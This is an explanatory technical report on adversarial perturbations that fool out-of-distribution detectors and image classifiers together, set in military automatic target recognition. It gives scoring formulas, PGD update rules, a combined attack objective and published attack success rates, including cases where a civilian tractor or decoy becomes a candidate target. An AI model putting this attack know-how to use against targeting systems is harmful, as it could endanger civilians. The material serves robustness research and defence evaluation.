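# Adversarial inputs that fool out-of-distribution detectors and classifiers together

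## How a target classifier and an out-of-distribution detector work together

Automatic target recognition software assigns objects in sensor data to target classes, such as types of vehicle. The data may come from an ordinary camera, an infrared imager or a radar. Recent systems usually use a neural network that has learned a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, so they have trouble with anything else, such as civilian vehicles, wreckage or equipment missing from the training set. Researchers often add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores each input and rejects those below a threshold. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned from are in-distribution. All others are OOD, and those discussed here are mostly objects of no trained class, or novel objects. Small computed changes to an image, and printed patterns or decoys in the scene, can fool both components together,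 so that the detector accepts a novel object and the classifier labels it with confidence.

Here, "detector" always means the OOD detector. Target-recognition engineers also use the word for an earlier stage that finds candidate objects in a wide scene and cuts them out. The OOD detector works on these cut-out objects.

### A fixed list of classes

Suppose a classifier has been trained to recognise only tanks, armoured carriers and trucks. Given an image of a farm tractor, it must return one of those three classes, quite possibly "truck", because it has no output for "none of these". *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and VS, 2022) describes this as the normal condition of the field. Existing algorithms are designed on the assumption that they will encounter only the classes in their training data, and they are not robust to others.

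Radar researchers call such objects confusers. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) tested confuser rejection on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) also used MSTAR, but treated seven of its ten classes, chosen at random, as known and the other three as novel. A classifier also trained on sample outliers separated known from novel objects better at every setting tested. Holding out classes this way provides real radar signatures of unknown vehicles, but only of the few types in the collection.

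### From pixels to a label or a rejection

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Successive layers convert it into features, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarise shape and texture. The last layer converts the features into one number per class, the logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

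$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier assigns the image $x$ to the class with the highest probability. Meanwhile, the detector computes a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system accepts the image as in-distribution; otherwise, the system rejects it.

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the three-class system handles a truck and a tractor. It lists side by side two of the scores described in the next part, the highest softmax probability and the energy score.

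| | Truck (familiar) | Tractor (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for tank, carrier, truck | 2, 3, 9 | −2, −1, 5 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Energy score | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| Output with a softmax threshold of 0.95 | "truck" | "truck" |
| Output with an energy threshold of 7 | "truck" | rejected |

*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gives a class only for inputs the detector accepts and marks the rest as anomalous. For a real truck, an operator would see "truck", perhaps with a probability. For a rejected tractor, the operator would see a mark such as "unknown" and could look again. If the detector accepted the tractor instead, the output would look exactly like that for a truck, and the operator could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

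Many out-of-distribution detectors reuse the target classifier's features or logits, so one pass through the network serves both, although diagrams usually show the detector as a gate in front of the classifier. Song and colleagues found that detectors built on the classifier's features generally let through far fewer novel images than detectors trained separately. However, this sharing also means that the detector and classifier are not independent checks on the same input.

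### Three scores

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability itself, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

A classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Random noise fed into a handwritten-digit classifier received an average top probability of 91%. But real digits scored higher than noise images about nine times in ten, and that ordering is all a detector needs.

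Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, refined the baseline into a detector called ODIN. It divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and shifts each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for familiar images than for novel ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

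The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy as the negative of this quantity, then flip the sign so that a high energy score means in-distribution. They also show that the logarithm of the baseline score, the highest softmax probability, equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Softmax therefore keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level, so the truck and the tractor in the table both score 0.997 although each of the tractor's logits is 4 lower. The overall level is informative because training tends to raise the energy score on familiar images. In their experiments, a familiar photograph and a novel image of a house number received softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

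The energy score has a weakness too. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others, even when the evidence for a particular image is no stronger. A novel object that resembles such a class can therefore score as more familiar than it should. *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting the average logits for familiar images before computing the score.

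The Mahalanobis score works one layer earlier, on the features $\phi(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class in the training data, and one matrix $\Sigma$ that records how features vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

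$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_k \; -\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)$$

With a single feature that has a standard deviation of 2, an image 6 units from the nearest class average would score −9, because it is three standard deviations away and the score is the negative square of that distance. A score near zero means the image is close to a known class.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained with a different method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best detector depended on how the network had been trained, and training that raised classification accuracy beyond the usual level slightly worsened detection on average.

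### Setting the threshold and measuring the result

Engineers can set the threshold $\lambda$ using only familiar images. They score a held-out set of these images and choose $\lambda$ so that 95% pass, accepting that one genuine target in twenty will go to the operator as unknown.

Two metrics describe how well the detector distinguishes in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

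Suppose three images of familiar vehicles score 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0, and two images of novel ones score 6.8 and 4.0. Of the six possible pairs of a familiar and a novel image, the familiar image scores higher in all but one (6.0 against 6.8), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the familiar images. With only three, it must accept them all, so it has to drop to 6.0. The novel image that scored 6.8 is then accepted too, so FPR95 is one in two, or 50%.

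FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, Liu and colleagues report that replacing the softmax score with energy cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33% across six sets of novel images. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. A buyer who saw only the AUROC figures would hardly notice the improvement, though a third of the novel images still passed the detector even with energy.

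Both numbers also depend on which novel images the tester picks. In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a Mahalanobis detector accepted 7.3% of novel images from ImageNet but 76.5% of assorted internet photographs. Neither number accounts for how common novel objects are. Suppose a sensor picks up 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to trained classes, and FPR95 is 33%. The system accepts 95 of those 100 and 297 of the 900 novel vehicles, so about three out of four labels that reach the operator are false.

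Papers use conflicting names for these error rates. Song and colleagues and Liang and colleagues count "in-distribution" as the positive result, so they call the share of missed OOD inputs a false positive rate. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, call it a false negative rate, although several of them also wrote the 2020 paper with Song. From here on, this report uses "novel inputs accepted" instead of either name, except in the fixed abbreviation FPR95.

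### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

All the figures so far are for unaltered images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong output. Researchers limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

An ordinary digital image stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey of 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. Most viewers would see no difference in a busy photograph, and perhaps a faint grain in a clear sky. A budget of 1/255 allows the smallest change that such a file can record. Some papers write the 8/255 budget as 8, and others rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1 and write 0.031.

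To find the most damaging change within the budget, an attacker can use the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step in that direction. It is cheap, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule as

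$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss (the network's error on the correct label $y$), $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. The operation $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the edge of the budget. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and is pushed upwards at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

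An attacker cannot increase the loss on the correct label of a novel object, because none of the classifier's labels is correct. Sehwag and colleagues instead choose a target class and reverse the sign of the gradient step to lower the loss for that class. The same procedure can raise a detector's score, since softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores also have gradients.

PGD searches for a damaging perturbation, and a longer search can find a more damaging one. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to be as damaging as possible within the budget. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under an attack with one large step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. If an attack fails, a different or longer search may therefore still find an input that fools the network.

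The per-pixel budget limits changes to a stored image. To make those changes directly, an opponent would need access to the data between the sensor and the classifier. Someone who can only paint or build things in the scene faces other limits, such as viewing angle and weather, which the budget does not measure.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. On knowledge, three levels recur in the literature.

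A white-box attacker has full access to the system, including its weights, training data and any defences, and can therefore compute exact gradients. Sehwag and colleagues assume this access in most of their tests because a defence that works only while its design stays secret offers weak protection. A query-only attacker can submit inputs and read the output probabilities, and must estimate gradients from many queries. Sehwag and colleagues used this kind of access to attack a commercial content-moderation service. A transfer attacker has no access to the target, and instead computes perturbations on a substitute network, hoping they will also work on the target.

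The same experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows how much the difference matters. The target network kept 50.0% accuracy when seven-step PGD was computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when it was computed on a separately trained copy. When the copy was trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as on clean images. The target's adversarial training probably helped against the attacks computed on copies, since the researchers also found that such training reduces transfer. An undefended network may do worse.

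How much access to assume an attacker has to a military sensor is a matter of judgement. An opponent who has captured a working unit and extracted its software has close to white-box access. One who knows only the sensor type and has public images of the vehicles is a transfer attacker. Query access is harder to imagine, because the opponent would need to see how the system labels each attempt.

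## What it means to fool the detector and the classifier at once

An opponent who wants a farm tractor to appear on an operator's screen as a tank has to fool two components. The detector must accept the image, and the classifier must label it "tank" with a high probability. A joint failure occurs when both happen for the same image of a novel object.

### Joint failure and three similar errors

Let $x$ be the image of a novel object and $\delta$ the perturbation that an attacker adds to it. The system suffers a joint failure if

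$$S(x+\delta) \geq \lambda \quad\text{and}\quad \max_k \, p_k(x+\delta) \geq c, \qquad \text{where } \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

As before, $S$ is the detector's score, $\lambda$ its threshold and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$. An operator, or software that acts on the label, treats the label as confident once its probability reaches $c$, for example 0.9. The last condition limits the change to each pixel to the budget $\varepsilon$. An attacker who wants one particular class $T$ needs $p_T$ itself to reach $c$.

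Some published definitions cover fooling only the classifier or only the detector. Sehwag and colleagues define an OOD adversarial example as a novel input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gives it a chosen class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, define their attacks only by the detector's decision.

An unaltered novel object can also pass the detector by chance. This is a joint failure only if the classifier is confident too, and even then the attacker hasn't chosen the label. Sehwag and colleagues consider unaltered objects of little use to an attacker for both reasons. In their example with a CIFAR-10 classifier, unaltered novel images received labels from "truck" to "frog", with a mean confidence of 0.53. After perturbation, the classifier labeled them all "cat", with a mean confidence of 1.00.

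The usual adversarial example is a slightly altered image of a familiar object, such as a tank that the classifier now labels "truck". Researchers disagree about whether an OOD detector should reject such images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) count them as out-of-distribution because they typically lie slightly off the set of natural images. Chen and colleagues count them as in-distribution because a small change to the image doesn't change what the object is. On their view, the detector is right to accept the altered image of the tank, and only the classifier has failed.

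In practice, detectors accept most such images. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 to fool the classifier, then ran them through nine detectors. The detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of them, at thresholds that would reject 5% of unaltered familiar images. An OOD detector is therefore a poor safeguard against ordinary misclassification.

An attacker can also make the detector reject a familiar object, so that the system reports a real tank to the operator as "unknown" instead of giving it a false label.

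### Outlier and inlier attacks

Chen and colleagues distinguish outlier attacks, which make the detector accept a novel object, from inlier attacks, which make it reject a familiar one. In their self-driving car example, the detector accepts a mailbox after an outlier attack, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the car reacts to a sign that is not there. After an inlier attack, the detector rejects a real stop sign and the car fails to stop. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) calls these OOD→ID and ID→OOD attacks.

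For a target-recognition system, the two attacks have different consequences:

| | Outlier attack | Inlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the scene | Novel, such as a tractor | Familiar, such as a tank |
| Detector's score | Rises past the threshold | Falls below the threshold |
| What the operator sees | A target class, perhaps with high confidence | "Unknown" |
| Consequence for targeting | A civilian vehicle or a decoy becomes a candidate target | A real target waits for review or drops out of the list |

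How much an inlier attack matters depends on what happens to rejected objects. If an operator reviews each one, the attack takes up the operator's time, and many such rejections could overload the operator. If the software discards them, the tank goes unreported.

An outlier attack gets the object past the detector, but this is only part of a joint failure because the classifier may still give the object an uncertain label or one that is of no use to the attacker.

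An opponent might also use both attacks in the same scene. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that this is strictly harder to defend against because it effectively doubles the perturbation budget. Suppose a tank scores 9, a tractor scores 5, and a perturbation can move either score by 3. Lowering only the tank's score gives 6 against 5, and raising only the tractor's gives 9 against 8, so the tank still scores higher. Doing both gives 6 against 8, and no threshold can then accept the tank while rejecting the tractor.

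### Why one perturbation often achieves both aims

When the detector uses the softmax score, an attacker who fools the classifier has usually fooled the detector too. Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.8 and the attacker wants the label "tank". If the probability of "tank" reaches 0.8, the other classes share at most 0.2, so "tank" must be the top class. The detector's score is that same top probability, so it also reaches the threshold. Sehwag and colleagues argue that this holds for confidence-based detectors in general, since a perturbation that produces a confident, chosen label also gets the image accepted.

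An invented example shows how little change this can take. A novel vehicle, such as a combine harvester, receives logits of 1.2 for tank, 0.9 for carrier and 0.7 for truck. Its top probability is 0.43, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 rejects it. The image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, the tank logit in this example is a weighted sum of those values, with positive and negative weights whose absolute values average 0.05.

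With a budget of 8/255, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds a little to the logit, and the total is

$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

With the other two logits held fixed, the result is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for tank, carrier, truck | 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 | 6.0, 0.9, 0.7 |
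| Highest softmax probability | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Output with a softmax threshold of 0.8 | rejected | "tank" |
| Energy score | 2.1 | 6.0 |

The large effect comes from the number of inputs. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the logit by only about 0.09, because most of the contributions would cancel. The attacker chooses the sign of every change so that all the contributions add up. In this example, even a budget of 3/255 would be enough, raising the probability to 0.82.

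A real network is not linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. The other logits would also move, and a pixel already at full brightness cannot get brighter. The example therefore explains the mechanism but does not predict a success rate. Novel objects may also be easier to attack than familiar ones. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the observation that small perturbations change detector scores more for novel inputs than for familiar ones.

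With the energy score, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector are close but not identical aims. An attacker can raise the probability of "tank" by raising its logit or by lowering the others. In the table, the tank logit rose and the energy score rose with it. If the tank logit instead stays at 1.2 and the other two each fall by 4.8, the probability of "tank" again reaches 0.99, but the energy score drops from 2.1 to 1.2, so the detector is more likely to reject the image than before. To fool an energy detector as well, an attacker has to raise the tank logit. An attack that maximizes only the gap between the tank logit and the others might do either.

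### When the attacker needs a combined objective

Some detectors do not use the classifier's output. The Mahalanobis score measures distance in the network's feature space, and other systems train a separate network to tell familiar inputs from novel ones. Raising a class probability does not necessarily raise either score. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote one attack for the softmax-based detectors and another that follows the gradient of the Mahalanobis detector's score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues likewise changed their attack for a detector with a separate network, and they warn that an attack aimed at the wrong quantity can make a detector look more robust than it is.

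To cause a joint failure against such a system, the attacker puts both requirements into one objective and looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximises

$$J(\delta) = \min\big(0,\; \log p_T(x+\delta) - \log c\big) \;+\; \beta \, \min\big(0,\; S(x+\delta) - \lambda\big)$$

The first term measures how far confidence in the chosen class falls short of the level $c$. The second measures how far the detector's score falls short of its threshold. Each term becomes zero once its requirement is met, so $J$ is zero exactly when the altered image causes a joint failure with label $T$. The positive weight $\beta$ balances the terms, because a log-probability and a squared distance have very different scales. Sehwag and colleagues used the same principle to defeat two tampering detectors by adding the detectors' own measurements to the attack's objective.

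The two terms can conflict, because a change that raises one may lower the other. To see how much this helps the defender in the linear example, suppose the detector's score is also a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and every weight in both sums has size 0.05. The attacker changes only the values whose two weights have the same sign, because changing any other value would raise one sum and lower the other by the same amount. If the signs agree for half of the values, as they would by chance, both sums rise by 2.4, half as much as in an attack on one of them alone. The harvester's probability of being a tank would still reach 0.89. The conflict protects the system fully only if the signs differ for almost all values, or if the detector's score starts so far below the threshold that the smaller increase can't bring it there.

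With a feature-distance score, changes that raise the class logit may raise the detector's score at first and then lower it. Suppose tanks average 10 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and the tank logit grows with the feature. A novel object at 4 has a Mahalanobis score of −9. Moving it towards 10 raises both the logit and the score, which reaches its maximum of 0 at 10. Beyond 10 the logit keeps growing but the score falls, returning to −9 at 16. An attack on the classifier alone may overshoot like this, so that the detector rejects the input. The combined objective discourages overshooting because its second term becomes negative again as soon as the score drops below the threshold.

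### High confidence far from the training data

A classifier can thus become more confident as an input moves away from its training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed an extreme case of this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, several years before most work on OOD detectors. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those that receive the highest probability for some class. A network trained on handwritten digits soon classified images that looked like static with 99.99% confidence.

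A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns of lines and shapes reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many successful patterns contained a few features typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. These tests included no OOD detector and set no perturbation budget, but a softmax detector would have accepted the most successful images at almost any threshold.

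Nguyen and colleagues suggest that classifiers can assign high confidence to unfamiliar images because they learn boundaries that divide the whole space of possible images into classes. The region classified as "baseball" can be vastly larger than the part that contains images of real baseballs. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, would receive high confidence even if it is nowhere near the training images.

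Hein and colleagues proved a precise version of this for networks built with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units remain active, the network's logits are linear functions of the input. The patterns of active units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it.

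Now multiply every value in an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The image moves along a straight line away from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions and the line cannot re-enter any of them, it must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on, the logit for class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region, and $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the image's values. The class with the largest such sum pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows with $\alpha$, and its softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes whose sums are 0.5 and 0.3, and with $a_k$ equal to zero for both, the top probability is 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$. The result holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical weights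 in any region.

Dividing the logits by a large constant, as ODIN does, only raises the $\alpha$ needed to reach the same confidence. Far out along the line, however, the energy score is close to the largest logit, so it grows without limit if the largest sum is positive and falls without limit if that sum is negative. The theorem doesn't cover the Mahalanobis score either, because that score measures distance, not confidence.

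Hein and colleagues acknowledge a significant limit of the theorem. It requires inputs that can grow without bound, but brightness values stop at 255. They tested how much this matters by scaling up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipping the values to the valid range. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence after clipping. The high confidence therefore persisted in valid images, although the proof does not guarantee it there. Infrared and radar sensors also have a limited range, but these tests used only digits and small photographs. The proof also does not cover networks that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, as many recent vision transformers do.

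Radial basis function networks can avoid the problem. They compute logits from distances to the training examples, and Hein and colleagues also prove that they give every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of those examples.

### Why the two error rates do not multiply

If the detector and classifier fail independently on novel objects, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. Suppose the detector accepts 10% of novel vehicles and the classifier confidently labels 20% of novel vehicles as hostile. Both would then fail on 2% of novel vehicles, or 20 in every 1,000.

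That calculation is valid only if the two errors are independent. Of 1,000 novel vehicles, the detector accepts 100 and the classifier confidently mislabels 200. Based on those two rates alone, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0, if none of the 100 are among the 200, to 10%, if all of them are. The upper end is five times the engineer's estimate.

A softmax detector puts the system at the bad end of that range. If the detector's threshold is at least as high as the operator's threshold for a confident label, every vehicle it accepts has a confident label. If all the trained classes are also hostile, as in the example with tanks, carriers and trucks, the joint rate is the full 10% and the classifier adds no protection.

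Using separate networks weakens this dependence but does not remove it. Nguyen and colleagues created fooling images with one ImageNet network and tested them on another with the same design but a different random starting point. The second network gave the same label to 64% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected from unrelated guesses among 1,000 classes. Only 6% of the images received at least 99% confidence from both networks. Agreement on the label was about 20% between two networks of different designs, so using different designs did help against images made for one network.

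Differences between networks gave less protection when the search included all of them. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs and evolved images to raise that average. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, they found images with an average of at least 90%, so each network gave at least 70%. All three networks were classifiers trained on the same photographs, so the result does not measure how many inputs would fool both a classifier and a detector that uses other data or another sensor. It is still a reason to test whether the two fail independently rather than assume it.

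Making either the classifier or the detector robust does not necessarily protect the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show this with points on a plane, some from two familiar classes and some novel. When they trained a small network on perturbed familiar points, it correctly labelled every point that a perturbation could reach from those classes. Small perturbations could still make a detector based on the same network's softmax score accept novel points as familiar. In this example, both components became robust only when the training included perturbed novel points as well as perturbed familiar ones.

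An attacker can change both the error rates and how often the errors overlap. The 10% and 20% rates are for unaltered vehicles. Suppose that after an attack with a combined objective, the detector accepts 90% of the altered images and the classifier confidently mislabels 95% of them. The detector rejects 10% and the classifier doesn't confidently mislabel 5%, so at least 85% of the images fool both, regardless of how the two errors are related.

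Published results often lack the data needed to calculate the joint rate. Chen and colleagues report three measures of the detector under attack but no measure of how the classifier labels the accepted images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report the detector's AUROC under one attack and the classifier's accuracy on familiar images under another. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), attacking the novel images lowers one detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.14, but the comparison does not include the classifier's labels. Sehwag and colleagues come closer to measuring the joint rate by listing both the success rate and the mean confidence of successful attacks for two detectors.

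AUROC cannot give the joint rate because it doesn't depend on a threshold or a class label. FPR95 sets an upper limit on the joint rate, because an image that the detector rejects cannot be a joint failure. If researchers attack the detector and the classifier separately, the attacks can both succeed 90% of the time without producing any joint failures, because the perturbation that fools the detector may leave the classifier unsure, and the detector may still reject the one that fools the classifier.

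## Small perturbations against detectors with no defence

Since 2019, researchers have attacked detectors with no defence by adding small perturbations to novel images. In most of these tests, a change that few people would notice made the detector accept most of the images as in-distribution. Some detectors appeared to resist the attack, but often because it was weak or aimed at something else.

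### The first tests

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors on CIFAR-10, ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier. The classifier is a network that also trains on artificial images from the borders between classes and learns to give every class the same probability on them. Both detectors reject an image when the network's confidence is low, and their thresholds accepted 95% of familiar images.

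The novel images came from five sources. For each image, the researchers picked a CIFAR-10 class at random and used 100 PGD steps to raise the probability of that class. The attack did not use the detector's score. The table gives the share of perturbed images that each detector accepted.

| Source of novel images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
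| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12, photographs of everyday objects | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Assorted internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, ODIN accepted fewer than 22% of the images from any source. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it accepted between 69% and 82% of the photographs and digits. When attacks on the internet photographs succeeded, the classifier gave the chosen class a mean probability of 0.97. Most of the accepted images therefore probably received the chosen label too, although the researchers did not count how many did.

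Whether noise was an exception depended on the network. ODIN appeared to handle it well on the first network, but when the researchers repeated the noise attack on a network with a different design, ODIN accepted nearly 100% of the images.

The calibrated classifier accepted at most 47.5% of the perturbed images from any source, compared with 16.5% of unaltered ImageNet images and 11.7% of unaltered VOC12 images. When the researchers removed the limit on the size of the perturbation, the acceptance rate still did not approach 100%. This suggests that the search was failing, because an attacker with no limit could replace the novel image with a photograph of a real truck, which the detector would almost certainly accept. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack little useful information. A better attack might therefore push the acceptance rate above 47.5%.

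### Why the starting image matters

Adversarial training on familiar images makes the classifier harder to fool, but it does not necessarily solve the problem. Sehwag and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. Their experiment had no OOD detector, so it covers only the classifier's part of a joint failure.

Against an ordinary network, the attack produced the chosen class almost every time. Against the adversarially trained one, it succeeded in 22.9% of attempts that started from CIFAR-10 images. Starting from novel images usually worked much better:

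| Starting image | Attacks that produced the chosen class |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% |
| Random noise | 87.9% |

Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the correct label within a small region around each training image. Novel images usually lie outside all of these regions. For example, two plain grey images with brightness levels of 60 and 100 differ by 40 levels at every pixel, so a perturbation of 8 levels to each cannot make them identical. Training on perturbed versions of the first image does not directly constrain what the network does near the second. An attacker who starts from a novel object therefore searches where the network has had no such training.

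The gap was even wider for an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time when they started from digits and at least 95% of the time from every other source. Another digit classifier had a mathematical bound on its error, which remained correct but applied only to images close to digits. Attacks on it succeeded 0.6% of the time from digits and 72.1% of the time from ImageNet images.

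Success also depended on how freely the attacker could choose the label. The figures above are for randomly chosen target classes. When the researchers instead targeted the class that the network rated least probable for each starting image, the success rate of attacks starting from noise on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.9% to 7.1%, and no source of starting images gave a rate above 12.2%. An attacker who wants a tractor to receive any hostile label may therefore have a much easier task than one who needs it to be labelled as a particular type of tank.

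### Adding a class for everything else

Sehwag and colleagues also tried to defend the network by adding an eleventh "background" class for images that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then adversarially trained the network on familiar images and 5,000 novel images from a single source. The system rejects any image it assigns to the background class.

An attack on this network succeeds only if the image receives the CIFAR-10 label the attacker chose, which also means the network did not reject it. The success rate therefore measures how often attacks fool detection and classification together, with no minimum confidence required.

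Training with ImageNet images cut the success rate of attacks from ImageNet from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training with VOC12 images instead cut it to 15.8%, which means much of the protection extended to a source the network had not seen. Accuracy on unaltered familiar images dropped only slightly, by at most 1 percentage point with one source of novel images and by 3.1 points with four.

These results are encouraging, but the attacker can choose objects that nobody thought to include in the background class. Sehwag and colleagues describe robustness to all novel inputs as the main unsolved problem. A vehicle classifier's background class would need to cover an open-ended list of civilian machines, wreckage, buildings and decoys.

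### Attacks on the detector's own score

The ODIN attacks worked by raising the probability of a class. An attacker can also target the detector's score directly, as Chen and colleagues did with two algorithms. Their algorithm for softmax-based detectors lowers the entropy of the class probabilities for novel images:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. Lowering the entropy makes the network confident, but does not let the attacker choose the class. The network might confidently classify an image of a tractor as a truck when the attacker wanted a tank. For familiar images, the algorithm instead pushes the probabilities towards equality, so that the detector rejects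 them.

The second algorithm attacks a Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from several layers of the network into one probability that the image is familiar. The attack changes this probability and ignores the class label. The detector normally perturbs each image before scoring it, much as ODIN does. Chen and colleagues left this step out of their attack, so an attack that included it might have done better.

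Both algorithms started at a random point within a budget of only 1/255 and took ten steps. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of novel images. Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a large collection of unrelated images.

| Detector | Novel images accepted, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.7% → 99.98% | 0.916 → 0.103 |
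| ODIN | 25.8% → 93.5% | 0.939 → 0.285 |
| Mahalanobis | 31.0% → 89.8% | 0.885 → 0.325 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.5% → 99.99% | 0.985 → 0.251 |
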